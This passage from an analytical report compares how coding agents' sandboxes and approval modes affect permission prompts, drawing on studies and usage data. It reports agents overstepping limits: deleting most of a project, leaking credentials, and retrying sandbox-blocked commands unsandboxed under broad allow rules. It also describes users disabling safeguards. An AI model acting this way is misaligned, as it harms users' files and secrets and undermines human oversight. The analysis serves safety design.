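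Rules about commands are harder to reuse. For a simple text replacement with `sed -i`, Codex wrapped the edit in a script that handled errors and checked the result, then offered to stop asking about `sed -i`. Accepting would have allowed any in-place edit of any file. A rule for the exact script would have been safe but useless, because the model was unlikely to write the same script twice. The longest command Codex generated for these one-step tasks was 330 characters long.

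In a separate test of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, Claude Code with YoloFS noticed the damage and undid it in 8. In the other 3, it accepted the changes, but they were still subject to the user's review.

That review doesn't count as a prompt in the 112-task experiment, because the agent can finish without it. If the user had reviewed the changes after every task, YoloFS would have averaged about 1.4 interactions per task, more than plain Claude Code. The review saves effort only in longer sessions, where one decision covers many changes.

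YoloFS also provides the cleanest comparison in the paper, because Claude Code's version and model are the same with and without it. Prompts fell from 0.8 to 0 inside the project, from 1.1 to 0.9 outside it, and from 0.9 to 0.4 overall, with hardly any extra tool calls. A boundary around files can therefore remove about half the prompts on these tasks without a change of product. But YoloFS differs from the sandboxes that vendors ship. It doesn't restrict the network, and it pauses a questionable access until the user answers, whereas an OS-level sandbox makes the access fail.

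### Different products and very small tasks

The comparison between Claude Code and Codex is weaker evidence because the two differ in much more than sandboxing. They use different models, which write different commands, and each has its own list of commands that run without a prompt.

Copilot and Claude Code both ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, and neither sandboxes commands by default, yet Copilot averaged 1.3 prompts and Claude Code 0.9. That gap of 0.4 is almost as large as the 0.5 between Claude Code and Codex, so it would take further evidence to attribute all of the second gap to Codex's sandbox. Codex's zero prompts inside the project are easier to attribute to the sandbox, since Codex's design lets sandboxed commands run there without approval.

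The tasks are also far simpler than ordinary programming. An agent fixing a bug may run the same test command twenty times, and a developer who stores an allow rule for it sees one prompt instead of twenty. Each task in the experiment took about one command, so stored rules could hardly reduce Claude Code's prompts. Its average and the reduction are therefore both probably too high as guides to longer sessions.

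Instructing agents to use shell commands shifts the results in the same direction for products that sandbox only the shell, because the test then excludes the edits that agents normally make with built-in tools.

The experiment used versions from early 2026: Claude Code 2.1.45, Codex 0.101.0, Copilot CLI 0.0.411 and Gemini CLI 0.29.0. All four predate Claude Code's switch to auto mode as its default.

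### Real session logs under four permission rules

Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, simulated permission prompts using logs of real work from 52 coding-agent sessions with 28,087 tool calls. A script counted the prompts that four sets of permission rules would have produced. The first set requires approval for every change. The second has an allowlist for edits inside the project and for common commands such as `git status` and `pytest`. In the third, the agent works in a sandboxed copy of the project and needs approval to merge its changes into the original. The fourth is Zhao's own system, Aegis OS, which adds temporary permissions that cover repeated actions.

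| Rules | Prompts | Share of tool calls | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every change | 14,974 | 53.3% | – |
| Allowlist | 8,016 | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| Sandboxed copy, approval to merge | 1,397 | 5.0% | 90.7% |
| Sandboxed copy with temporary permissions | 315 | 1.1% | 97.9% |

The allowlist removes nearly half of the prompts, and the sandboxed copy then removes 83 percent of the rest. In Zhao's logs, starting from an allowlist lowers the reduction only from 91 to 83 percent, so Cursor's existing allowlist may explain only a small part of the gap between its figure and Anthropic's. The drop is small because in 39 percent of shell calls the agent chained several commands or ran a short inline script, and an allowlist that matches the beginning of a command can't safely approve those.

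Zhao's percentages are probably too high for an ordinary sandbox. The copy covers file edits as well as shell commands, unlike Claude Code's sandbox. A replay also can't show how an agent would have reacted to a blocked command, and the extra calls in Codex suggest that such reactions are common. Zhao is the preprint's only author and designed the system that performs best in it. In five live sessions with Aegis OS, the script counts 35 prompts, but the logs record 15 approvals. Users may have answered some prompts in other ways, but the mismatch suggests that the modelled counts are rough.

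The drop from 1,397 prompts to 315 comes from approvals that stay valid for a while, not from tighter containment. Zhao's 50 scripted tasks produce 50 prompts when each merge needs its own approval, and 1 when a single permission lasts an hour. With the hour-long permission, all 50 merges still reach the developer's files, but the developer has agreed to 49 of them in advance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that every method now in use for reducing approval fatigue either widens what the system trusts or relies on a correctly configured sandbox.

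As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have counted one coding agent's permission prompts with an OS-level sandbox on and off. Related trials measure other outcomes. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), an agent's sandbox and approval settings stopped 88 test commands, and 45 of them went through once the researchers removed both. *Aletheia* (2026) removes a sandbox's permissions one at a time and checks whether the agent can still complete its task. Zhong and colleagues could fairly easily make the missing comparison with their driver by running the same 112 tasks with Claude Code's sandbox setting on and off.

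### Fewer prompts without a sandbox

A vendor can also reduce prompts by letting users write rules in advance or by having a model review each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared both methods with having users approve every action. The 113 participants had no professional software background and supervised an everyday assistant, so the study provides little direct evidence about coding. It is useful here because it measured people's time and decisions as well as the number of prompts.

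All participants watched the assistant go through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand into those that could run and those that needed the user's approval. The third group wrote a standing rule of "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

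| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The number of prompts fell much more than the time people spent on them. Automated review cut prompts by 44 percent but the time by only 16 percent, because the average time per prompt rose from about 8 to 12 seconds. The model let eight of the eleven necessary actions run and sent the user the other three, along with all seven unrequested ones, so the prompts it removed were probably the easy ones. User-written rules cut prompts by 39 percent and the time by 9 percent. Participants in that group spent roughly 31 seconds writing the rules, and Yan's adjusted estimate of the time saved is compatible with no saving. The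 rules might save time over a longer period, since users write them only once.

In the same way, the percentage of prompts removed may overstate the effort a sandbox saves, because approving the tenth run of a familiar test suite takes a moment, while deciding whether to let a command leave the sandbox may take some thought. Neither vendor has published how long its users spend on prompts.

After adjustment, the people who wrote their own rules also blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions than people who had to approve every action, by 20 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 32). The difference from automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

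Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and a rule let only 15 run automatically. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. They approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40 percent among people who had to approve everything.

Part of that difference could come from selection, because people who chose "never" for a category no longer saw prompts about it, leaving the remaining prompts to people more willing to consider such actions. Selection can't explain why the group as a whole let more of these actions run, however, and the study wasn't designed to find the reason. Yan suggests that the four categories may have been too broad for a firm answer, but most participants didn't give one even for private information, where "never" would have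 been the right rule because every such action was unrequested. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for that category, while 23 chose "ask."

The result for automated review is probably better than a real system would achieve. Yan's reviewing model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, so none ran without approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, an action that the classifier wrongly allows runs without a prompt.

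Narrower rules are a possible compromise. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* limits each "Always Allow" answer to a specific boundary, such as particular resources, and later calls inside that boundary run without a prompt. In the comparison system, "Always Allow" covers every use of the tool.

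## The prompts that remain and the prompts that sandboxes add

Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor request approval most often for network access. Builds download packages, tests call outside services, and pushes send commits to GitHub, so a sandbox with no network access interrupts ordinary work.

Writes outside the project also cause prompts. Anthropic gives `npm`, `kubectl` and `terraform` as examples of programs that may need to make such writes. The user can make another folder writable, but first has to find out which one the program uses.

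Tools outside the shell sandbox produce their own prompts. According to OpenAI, Codex always asks before it calls an external tool labelled destructive. Cursor has separate protections for browser tools, file deletions and changes outside the workspace, and each can require approval for an action that would otherwise run automatically. On October 1, 2026, Cursor also added an optional setting that better protects private files by making the agent ask before it reads files outside the workspace.

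Some programs don't work inside a sandbox. Docker is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. On macOS, the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail to verify the servers they connect to. Most database drivers ignore the proxy that carries the sandbox's network traffic, so they can't connect even to a host the user has allowed. When a program fails for one of these reasons, the agent has to run the command outside the sandbox or not use it.

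A few prompts appear even for commands that run inside the sandbox. With the sandbox in auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs `npm test` without asking but may ask about `FOO=bar npm test`, because a variable set in front of a command can change which program runs.

### Error, question or retry

The products respond differently when a command reaches the edge of the sandbox.

| What the command needs | Claude Code, Manual with auto-allow | Codex, Ask for approval | Cursor, Auto-review |
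|---|---|---|---|
| A host that is not allowed | The command waits while the user answers | Question to the user | Error, or a classifier review if the agent requested network access first |
| A write outside the project | Error, then a question if the agent retries outside the sandbox | Question to the user, sometimes after a failed attempt | Error, then a classifier review if the agent retries outside the sandbox |

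In Claude Code, the approval mode determines how a retry outside the sandbox is approved. In Manual mode the user sees a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)", in auto mode the classifier decides, and in `bypassPermissions` mode the retry runs without approval. Anthropic warns that a stored allow rule also covers the retry. If a user has allowed all `curl` commands, the agent may rerun one that the sandbox blocked, with full access and no prompt, which reduces the prompt count but removes the sandbox's protection.

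Codex doesn't prompt under the approval policy `never`, so the agent gets an error and does what it can within the limits. Cursor's Auto-review mode prompts the user only if the classifier has blocked an action and the agent still considers it justified.

### How error messages change the number of prompts

An agent can request escalation only if it understands that the sandbox caused a failure. Betts and colleagues first tried to help Cursor's agents recognize this by stating in the shell tool's description whether commands have file, git and network access and how to request more. They ran a few common tasks, looked for unexpected behavior and adjusted the text by hand. Agents still kept retrying blocked commands until the error messages included the restriction and sometimes a recommendation to escalate.

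Such a change can raise or lower the number of prompts even if the sandbox stays the same. Suppose 100 actions would each cause a prompt without a sandbox. The sandbox covers 90 of them and blocks 30 of those 90, and the 10 it doesn't cover still cause prompts. The total number of prompts then depends on how the agent responds to the 30 blocked actions.

| Invented agent behavior | Prompts | Reduction |
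|---|---|---|
| Retries the 30 commands unchanged, then gives up | 10 | 90% |
| Requests escalation for all 30 | 40 | 60% |
| Finds another way for 15 and requests escalation for 15 | 25 | 75% |
| Requests escalation in advance for all 30, and for 15 that would have worked | 55 | 45% |

The agent that gives up has the largest reduction in prompts but finishes the least work. Cursor's agents initially behaved somewhat like this, so the better error messages may have made the product more useful while increasing the number of prompts. Betts and colleagues don't report the number of prompts before and after the change.

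A clear error message can also prevent permission prompts. Jest, a JavaScript test runner, may hang in Claude Code's sandbox because it relies on watchman, a file-watching program that doesn't work there. If the error message identifies watchman as the cause, the agent can run `jest --no-watchman` inside the sandbox. Otherwise, it may ask to run the tests outside.

Sandboxed agents can also prompt for access that the settings already allow. In *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a thread on Cursor's forum from May 2026, a user reported a prompt for `curl apache.org` even though the domain was on Cursor's default list of allowed domains. Cursor replied that the model didn't know what was on the list and had requested general network access. Cursor checked this broad request against the user's settings and prompted before the command reached the filter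 that checks domains. The same thing happened with `gh pr list` after the user had allowed GitHub's API domain. One of the two suggested workarounds was to allow all network access inside the sandbox, which removes both the prompt and the network limit.

Claude Code avoids this problem in auto mode, where the model lists the hosts each command needs and the classifier reviews them with the command. If the command contacts a host that isn't on the list, Claude Code refuses the connection without a prompt and names the host in the result, so the agent can add it and try again. In Manual mode, Claude Code would ask the user instead. Anthropic introduced the host lists in version 2.1.271.

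### What 290 failure reports show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* has the best collection of evidence on sandboxes that get in the way. Besides running the 112-task experiment, Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

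The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack and 83 weaknesses that hadn't been shown to cause harm. To label the causes, they read 100 reports by hand and defined a set of categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports, so the researchers could compare its labels with their own on the first 100. They reviewed the agent's output and refined the definitions as they went. They don't give a rate of agreement between the human and machine labels in their account of the method, so small differences between categories don't mean much.

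Three of the categories bear on prompts and sandboxes. A report can fall into more than one.

| Category | Reports | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox fitted the work badly | 41 | 14% |
| The user had approved actions automatically | 80 | 28% |
| The prompt was uninformative | 31 | 11% |

Sandboxes in the first category blocked test suites, project builds and access to the GPU. Losing GPU access could make the agent nearly useless to someone developing machine-learning software. When a command fails in the sandbox, the harness offers to run it outside, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox entirely. Commands that had worked inside the sandbox then run without it too.

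Some of the 41 reports are about sandboxes that were too permissive rather than blocked work. For example, one sandbox let an agent delete project files, and another exposed credentials that the agent then leaked. The paper doesn't give separate counts.

A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, then left it off, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. Delete protection is separate from the sandbox, but a developer who disables a sandbox to get one build through could easily leave it off too.

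In the 80 reports of automatic approval, users had let the agent act without asking. Zhong and colleagues explain that these users accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In the 31 cases of uninformative prompts, the user saw a command but couldn't tell what it would do. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

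One reliable public report is enough to show that sandboxes can cause a particular problem, such as a blocked build. Public reports can't show how often the problem happens, because people write about failures and rarely about the hundreds of sandboxed commands that worked. A developer who fixes a blocked build by changing one setting probably doesn't report it either.

For the same reason, the 80 reports don't show that automatic approval makes harm more likely. If 28 percent of all sessions used automatic approval, about 28 percent of the failures would probably come from them even if prompts prevented nothing. The reports also focus on misuse of files, so they probably leave out most complaints about blocked network access, which Cursor considers the main reason for prompts.

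OpenAI has seen users get around prompts in similar ways. According to Trębacz and colleagues, frustrated Codex users switch to Full Access, approve commands they don't understand or write overly broad rules. A "sizable minority" inside the company had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. One employee's settings always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex agent with neither a sandbox nor approvals. These observations come from usage logs rather than complaints, so they are a useful check on the public reports. But OpenAI gives no counts, and it published the observations to introduce a feature that replaces these prompts.

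In the small *SideKernel* survey, 7 of the 33 people who had ever used a sandbox had stopped using one. That fits the same account, though they may have stopped for reasons other than prompts.

### The upkeep of sandbox settings

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance". According to Anthropic, each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires network or host access breaks isolation. The company was introducing auto mode, another way to avoid prompts, so it had a reason to emphasize the sandbox's drawbacks.

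The claim about network access is too strong for the current product, because `npm` and `curl` commands stay inside the sandbox when they connect to an allowed host through the proxy. The claim about host access is more accurate, because Docker still has to run outside the sandbox, as does any command on Linux that needs a direct connection to a server already running on the developer's machine.

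In Claude Code, users take a program out of the sandbox by adding a pattern to `excludedCommands`. The pattern `docker` matches only the command without arguments, so users have to write `docker *` to cover the rest. Even then, `npm ci && docker compose build` stays in the sandbox, because every command on the line has to match. A line that includes `cd` also stays in the sandbox. Whether an exclusion works can therefore depend on how the model writes the command.

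Excluding a command from the sandbox also weakens the protection. Docker Compose reads its instructions from a file in the project, and Anthropic warns that the agent could write that file and then run it outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

Anthropic has reduced some of this work. Sandboxed commands could originally write only to the working directory by default, according to an earlier edition of its sandbox documentation. They can now also write to a temporary folder and to any folder the user has added to the session. In auto mode, each command has its own list of hosts, so the user doesn't have to maintain a permanent list of domains.

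Between the two editions, however, the troubleshooting section grew from 7 entries to 15. The additions include problems with git over SSH, database clients, local servers and the clipboard. For developers who use these tools, "high-maintenance" is still a fair description of the sandbox. The longer list doesn't prove that the sandbox fails more often, because Anthropic may simply have documented old problems.

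Cursor does more of the configuration itself by providing a default list of nearly a hundred allowed domains. In *Cursor 2.5*, a forum thread about the new network controls, one user wrote that most of his projects needed only the npm registry and a couple of other addresses. The default list saves him some configuration but gives his agent far more access than most of those projects need. The list includes `github.com`, which Anthropic uses as an example of a broad domain through which data could leak.

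Overlapping settings add to the burden. A Cursor user reported in *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled* that adding a command to the allowlist had no effect with the sandbox on. Cursor confirmed this and agreed that the settings page was confusing. Yet in the `curl apache.org` thread, Cursor suggested adding the command to the allowlist to stop the prompt.

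OpenAI's *Auto-review* tells Codex users to "fix the boundary first" when too many ordinary actions need review. It recommends making specific extra folders writable and writing narrow rules, such as one for `cargo test` instead of one for every `python` command. The configuration OpenAI published from its own use of Codex is less strict about folders, since it makes all of `~/development` writable. This saves developers from configuring each project separately, but lets an agent working on one project change the others in that folder. OpenAI's centrally managed network policy allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

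These changes mostly shift the upkeep from the developer to Cursor's default list, OpenAI's administrators or Anthropic's classifier. The developer answers fewer prompts, but the sandbox's safety depends on the choices made in the developer's place.

### Whether boundary prompts tell the user more

When a command tries to do something the sandbox blocks, the resulting prompt can give the user information that the command's text doesn't. For example, if sandboxed tests try to contact an unfamiliar host, the user learns that the tests need something the project hasn't needed before. Zed's prompts can name the host or file path involved, and the user can allow access for a single action or for longer. The user still doesn't know what data the command would send to the host.

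Requests to run a whole command outside the sandbox are less helpful. A command approved at Claude Code's "Bash command (unsandboxed)" prompt runs with full access, so the user must again guess its effects from its text.

Most boundary crossings also appear to be harmless. In the Codex snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer model denied 7 of 720 requests, or 0.97 percent. If it would have denied none of the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, its denial rate across all actions would be 0.07 percent, about one-fourteenth as high. By that measure, boundary prompts are much better targeted than prompts for every action. But a user who made the same decisions as the reviewer would still approve about a hundred requests for each one denied. Trębacz and colleagues say the requests are often mundane network calls or simple Python scripts.

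The reviewer's denials are only a rough guide to danger, because it can approve harmful requests and deny harmless ones. It approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that users had approved. The rest could be mistakes by either the users or the reviewer.

Boundary prompts probably become routine when they repeat. If the user saves the answer to a prompt about a host, that prompt doesn't appear again, so each host prompt is about a new host. A team that runs its tests through Docker may see the same request to leave the sandbox on every run, and its developers will soon know their answer before they read the request. An allow rule can stop the prompt, but a broad one such as `docker *` would also approve an unusual Docker command that they might have wanted to see.

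With a sandbox on, a developer who approves prompts by reflex makes fewer careless approvals, but each is more likely to remove a protection. Without a sandbox, many of these approvals are for test runs and builds that would have been harmless anyway. Those commands no longer produce prompts in a sandbox, and many of the remaining prompts are requests to give a command access that the sandbox would otherwise deny.

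## How often developers let agents run without asking

Developers can also avoid permission prompts without a sandbox by telling the agent not to ask. The best data on how often they do this come from Anthropic, which can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because it runs the product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's public API, which customers use to build their own agents.

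### Auto-approval, interruptions and long turns

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used "full auto-approve" in about 20 percent of their sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. The study's main text doesn't define the term, but a caption describes it as letting Claude run without any manual approval. A session could therefore qualify if the user started it in `bypassPermissions` mode, if stored allow rules covered every action, or if the sandbox covered every action. Auto mode can't explain the figures because Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it to customers on March 24, five weeks after the study.

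Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. Anthropic presents the increase as a sign of active monitoring, but the news site The Decoder wrote of the same numbers that experienced users "don't intervene much more often."

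New and experienced users both rarely interrupt the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 interactive sessions, reports that each user message leads to around 10 actions on average. At that average, a new user interrupts about once in 200 actions and an experienced user about once in 110. By contrast, a developer in Manual mode gets a chance to object before almost every edit and command.

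The February study also measured how long turns lasted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, so by January about one turn in a thousand ran longer than 45 minutes. The median stayed near 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

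Turn length is a poor measure of how often people let the agent act without approval, because it also depends on the model's speed and the task's difficulty. Anthropic considers a turn over when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. It doesn't say whether a permission prompt counts as a question, so some of the 45-minute turns may include approvals.

### The experienced users are also the heaviest users

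The figures for experience cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. The study appeared 152 days later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. The figures therefore compare new users in general with an unusually active minority.

The share of auto-approved sessions could double without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 8 of the 20 and 12 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the share who auto-approve rises from 20 percent of new users to 40 percent of experienced ones. This explanation is plausible because people who don't mind running an agent unsupervised may well use it more. Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time to rule it out, and the published curve doesn't show whether it did.

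Anthropic names two other complications. Claude Code's default at the time required approval for each action, so some of the change may come from users finding a setting they already wanted. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input and so lead to more interruptions.

### What users had stored in their settings

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands as of June 2026. It also reports that 62 percent of users had either used `bypassPermissions` or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

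Some of these rules allow almost anything. Anthropic writes that 5 percent "allow any shell command outright" and another 43 percent have rules for interpreters such as `python` or `node`. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule like `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent do nearly anything the user can do.

It isn't clear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who wrote a rule. In the first case, 48 percent of active users have an almost unlimited rule, and just 1.5 percent have written only narrower ones. In the second, about 24 percent of active users have an almost unlimited rule. The second interpretation seems more likely, because narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` are common examples and it would be odd if so few users wrote only those.

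Anthropic also says "that share" was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, but doesn't specify which share it means. If it means the 49.5 percent, growth must have been slower earlier, because at that pace nobody would have had a rule a year before.

The 62 percent figure doesn't distinguish between a user who turned off nearly all prompts for months and one who clicked "don't ask again" once for a test command. It also appears to cover anything a user has ever done, so it can remain high even if most of those users now approve commands by hand.

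The 25 percent figure is a share of sessions, so people who start more sessions have more effect on it. For example, if 5 of 100 users each start 20 bypass sessions a week and the other 95 start a total of 300 ordinary sessions, 25 percent of sessions begin in bypass mode even though only 5 percent of users choose it. Anthropic doesn't give the share of users who choose bypass mode.

Anthropic published these figures in a post that argues for replacing manual approval with a classifier. High rates of bypassing and broad rules support that argument because they suggest that manual approval already missed much of what agents did. Outsiders can't see how Anthropic chose which figures to publish.

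### Why the figures don't form a trend

The 20, 40 and 25 percent figures count different things, so they are not evidence that unsupervised use rose or fell between February and June.

| Measure | Value | Counted over | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approval | About 20%, over 40% with experience | Sessions | People who signed up after September 19, 2025 |
| Interruption | About 5%, about 9% with experience | Turns | People who signed up after September 19, 2025 |
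| Manually created shell allow rule | 49.5% | Users | Active command-line users in June 2026 |
| Ever bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" | 62% | Users | Not stated |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Sessions | Interactive sessions, apparently in mid-2026 |

A session that starts in Manual mode but needs no approvals because allow rules cover everything may count as full auto-approval but not as a bypass session. The reverse can happen when a user starts in bypass mode and then switches to Manual. Experience also makes a large difference in the February data, so a group with more newcomers would have a lower share even if each person behaved as before.

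Anthropic's session studies also exclude non-interactive use, such as agents started by scripts, where usually nobody is present to answer a prompt. Anthropic says this use makes up a substantial share of Claude Code activity.

### Trust or escape from prompts

Anthropic interprets the February results as a shift in supervision, from new users checking each action before it happens to experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, users auto-approve actions because they have gradually come to trust the agent, and the prompts they give up had become of little use to them.

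A less favorable interpretation is that people turn off prompts because they are tired of answering them. Anthropic has described the sandbox and the skip-permissions flag as the two ways users could avoid approval fatigue. According to the August post, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because this fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing permission checks entirely. OpenAI has likewise described frustrated Codex users switching to Full Access. All these statements come from companies introducing or selling an alternative to prompts, but they are consistent with the public failure reports, in which users accepted automatic approval to avoid hundreds of questions.

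If developers leave Manual mode because it prompts them too often, a sandbox that removes most prompts might keep them from choosing a riskier option. If they leave because they trust the agent, they would probably turn prompts off anyway, and the sandbox would be useful mainly for limiting the damage from mistakes.

The rise in interruptions seems to be evidence of trust, but the published averages don't show whether the interruptions come from people who auto-approve actions or people who approve them by hand. Suppose auto-approved sessions account for 20 percent of new users' turns and 40 percent of experienced users' turns. The overall rate would rise from 5 to 9 percent if users always interrupted 21 percent of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1 percent in the others. People who auto-approve would then be watching closely. But the rate would also reach 9 percent if experienced users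 interrupted only 5 percent of their auto-approved turns and about 12 percent of the rest, which would mean that the people approving by hand were the ones watching closely. Interruption rates for each approval mode would settle this, but Anthropic's post gives them only by experience and task complexity.

The reasons for interrupting are informative too. A model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions for Anthropic and produced these as the most common:

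- The user supplied missing technical context or a correction (32 percent).
- The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent).
- The user had enough help to continue alone (7 percent).
- The user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing or deploying (7 percent).
- The requirements had changed (5 percent).

Most of this is ordinary management of the work. Some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but preventing harm isn't a separate category. The list shows that many users notice when the agent is going in the wrong direction, but not that they would notice a dangerous command in time.

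Developers who supervise by interrupting may act too late, because the agent doesn't wait for their approval as it does with a permission prompt. An upload or a deletion can finish within a second. Half of all turns end within about 45 seconds, so a developer who steps away briefly can miss a whole turn. Anthropic acknowledged in May 2026 that this kind of supervision is fallible because it depends on users being technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent drifts. It expects the problem to grow as agents write more ambitious shell commands and people run several agents at once.

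Data from the public API fit both interpretations. Claude classified 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks as involving a person, compared with 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which is close to the fatigue argument, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks, which is close to the trust argument. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where manual checks found none.

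The later study has the same ambiguity. In sessions where the user seemed expert at the task, each message led to about 12 actions, compared with about 5 for novices. Anthropic treats this as experts getting more work out of each instruction. But longer chains of actions also mean more permission prompts for anyone in Manual mode, so experts have both more reason to trust the agent and more reason to be tired of its questions. (Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code.)

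Anthropic's internal figures show a different pattern from the February curves. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. Less intervention can therefore accompany better results, but these figures don't show that it caused them, because the models and the product improved over the same months. The sandbox also launched in that period, but the post doesn't specify whether answering a permission prompt counts as an intervention, so the 39 percent drop can't be used to check the 84 percent figure.

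To test the two interpretations, Anthropic could turn the sandbox on for randomly chosen new users and compare how many of them later start sessions in bypass mode with how many other new users do. If people leave Manual mode because of the prompts, fewer of the sandboxed users should switch. If they leave because they trust the agent more, the sandbox should make little difference.

### Codex, Copilot, Cursor and independent surveys

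OpenAI, GitHub and Cursor don't appear to have published comparable shares for their approval modes. OpenAI mentions staff who allowed every `python` command, which resembles Anthropic's finding about interpreter rules, but it gives no number. Cursor's figure for sandbox use doesn't show how many of the other requests run in Run Everything mode. In its August post, Anthropic compares how well Codex's Auto-review and Full Access modes resist attacks, but doesn't report how many people use them.

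There is little independent evidence, and most of it addresses other questions, as the small *SideKernel* survey does with sandbox use. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar that found experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by an agent, which is consistent with the auto-approval figures. But accepting code is different from letting an agent run commands without asking, because a developer can still read, test and revert the code, while a command may have taken effect before anyone looks at it.

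All of the detailed usage shares are therefore for one product. They may not apply to Codex, which has a sandbox on by default, so its users see fewer prompts and have less reason to turn them off.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic made auto mode generally available on July 10, 2026, and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. Both changes came before anyone had established why users were leaving Manual mode.

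The change has since spread further. Anthropic's changelog records these steps:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| September 25 | Interactive sessions through outside cloud providers, or with telemetry off, start in auto mode |
| September 28 | Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan and provider |
| September 29 | Scripted runs through outside providers, or with telemetry off, also start in auto mode |
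| October 16 | Those scripted runs go back to Manual mode, as do scripted runs on a fresh installation |

The October step reversed part of the rollout after 17 days. In current versions, a scripted run with no approval mode set starts in Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, and the harness denies any action that nobody has approved in advance. The default for scripts therefore became stricter, even though the default for interactive work had become more permissive. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

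Users who had already chosen their own default keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch to auto mode. It also encourages the switch in other places. When a shell command needs approval in Manual mode, the prompt can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode." When a user approves a plan, auto mode is the first option.

Moving to auto mode increases oversight for some developers. Those who used to start every session in bypass mode now have a classifier checking most actions. Auto mode also sets aside allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as `Bash(python:*)`, so commands that those rules had let through go to the classifier. For developers who did read each prompt in Manual mode, the classifier's judgment replaces their own.

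Auto mode may also reduce how often Claude Code asks clarifying questions. According to Anthropic's documentation, it nudges the model to keep working without stopping for them, unless the user's instructions call for them. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and 11 percent of the times it stopped on its own were to request approval or confirmation.

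Anthropic doesn't appear to have published usage shares since the switch. New figures would be hard to compare with the old ones, because developers used to have to choose to run agents without manual approval, and it is now the default. A large increase would mostly reflect how many people left the setting unchanged.

### What remains of the 84 percent

Anthropic published the 84 percent reduction when Claude Code still asked before most commands by default. The figure could be accurate for people in Manual mode but matter little overall. The next table assumes that a Manual mode session produces 20 prompts without the sandbox and 84 percent fewer with it, and that sessions in auto or bypass mode produce none.

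| Invented mix of 100 sessions | Prompts without sandbox | Prompts with sandbox | Reduction | Prompts removed per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
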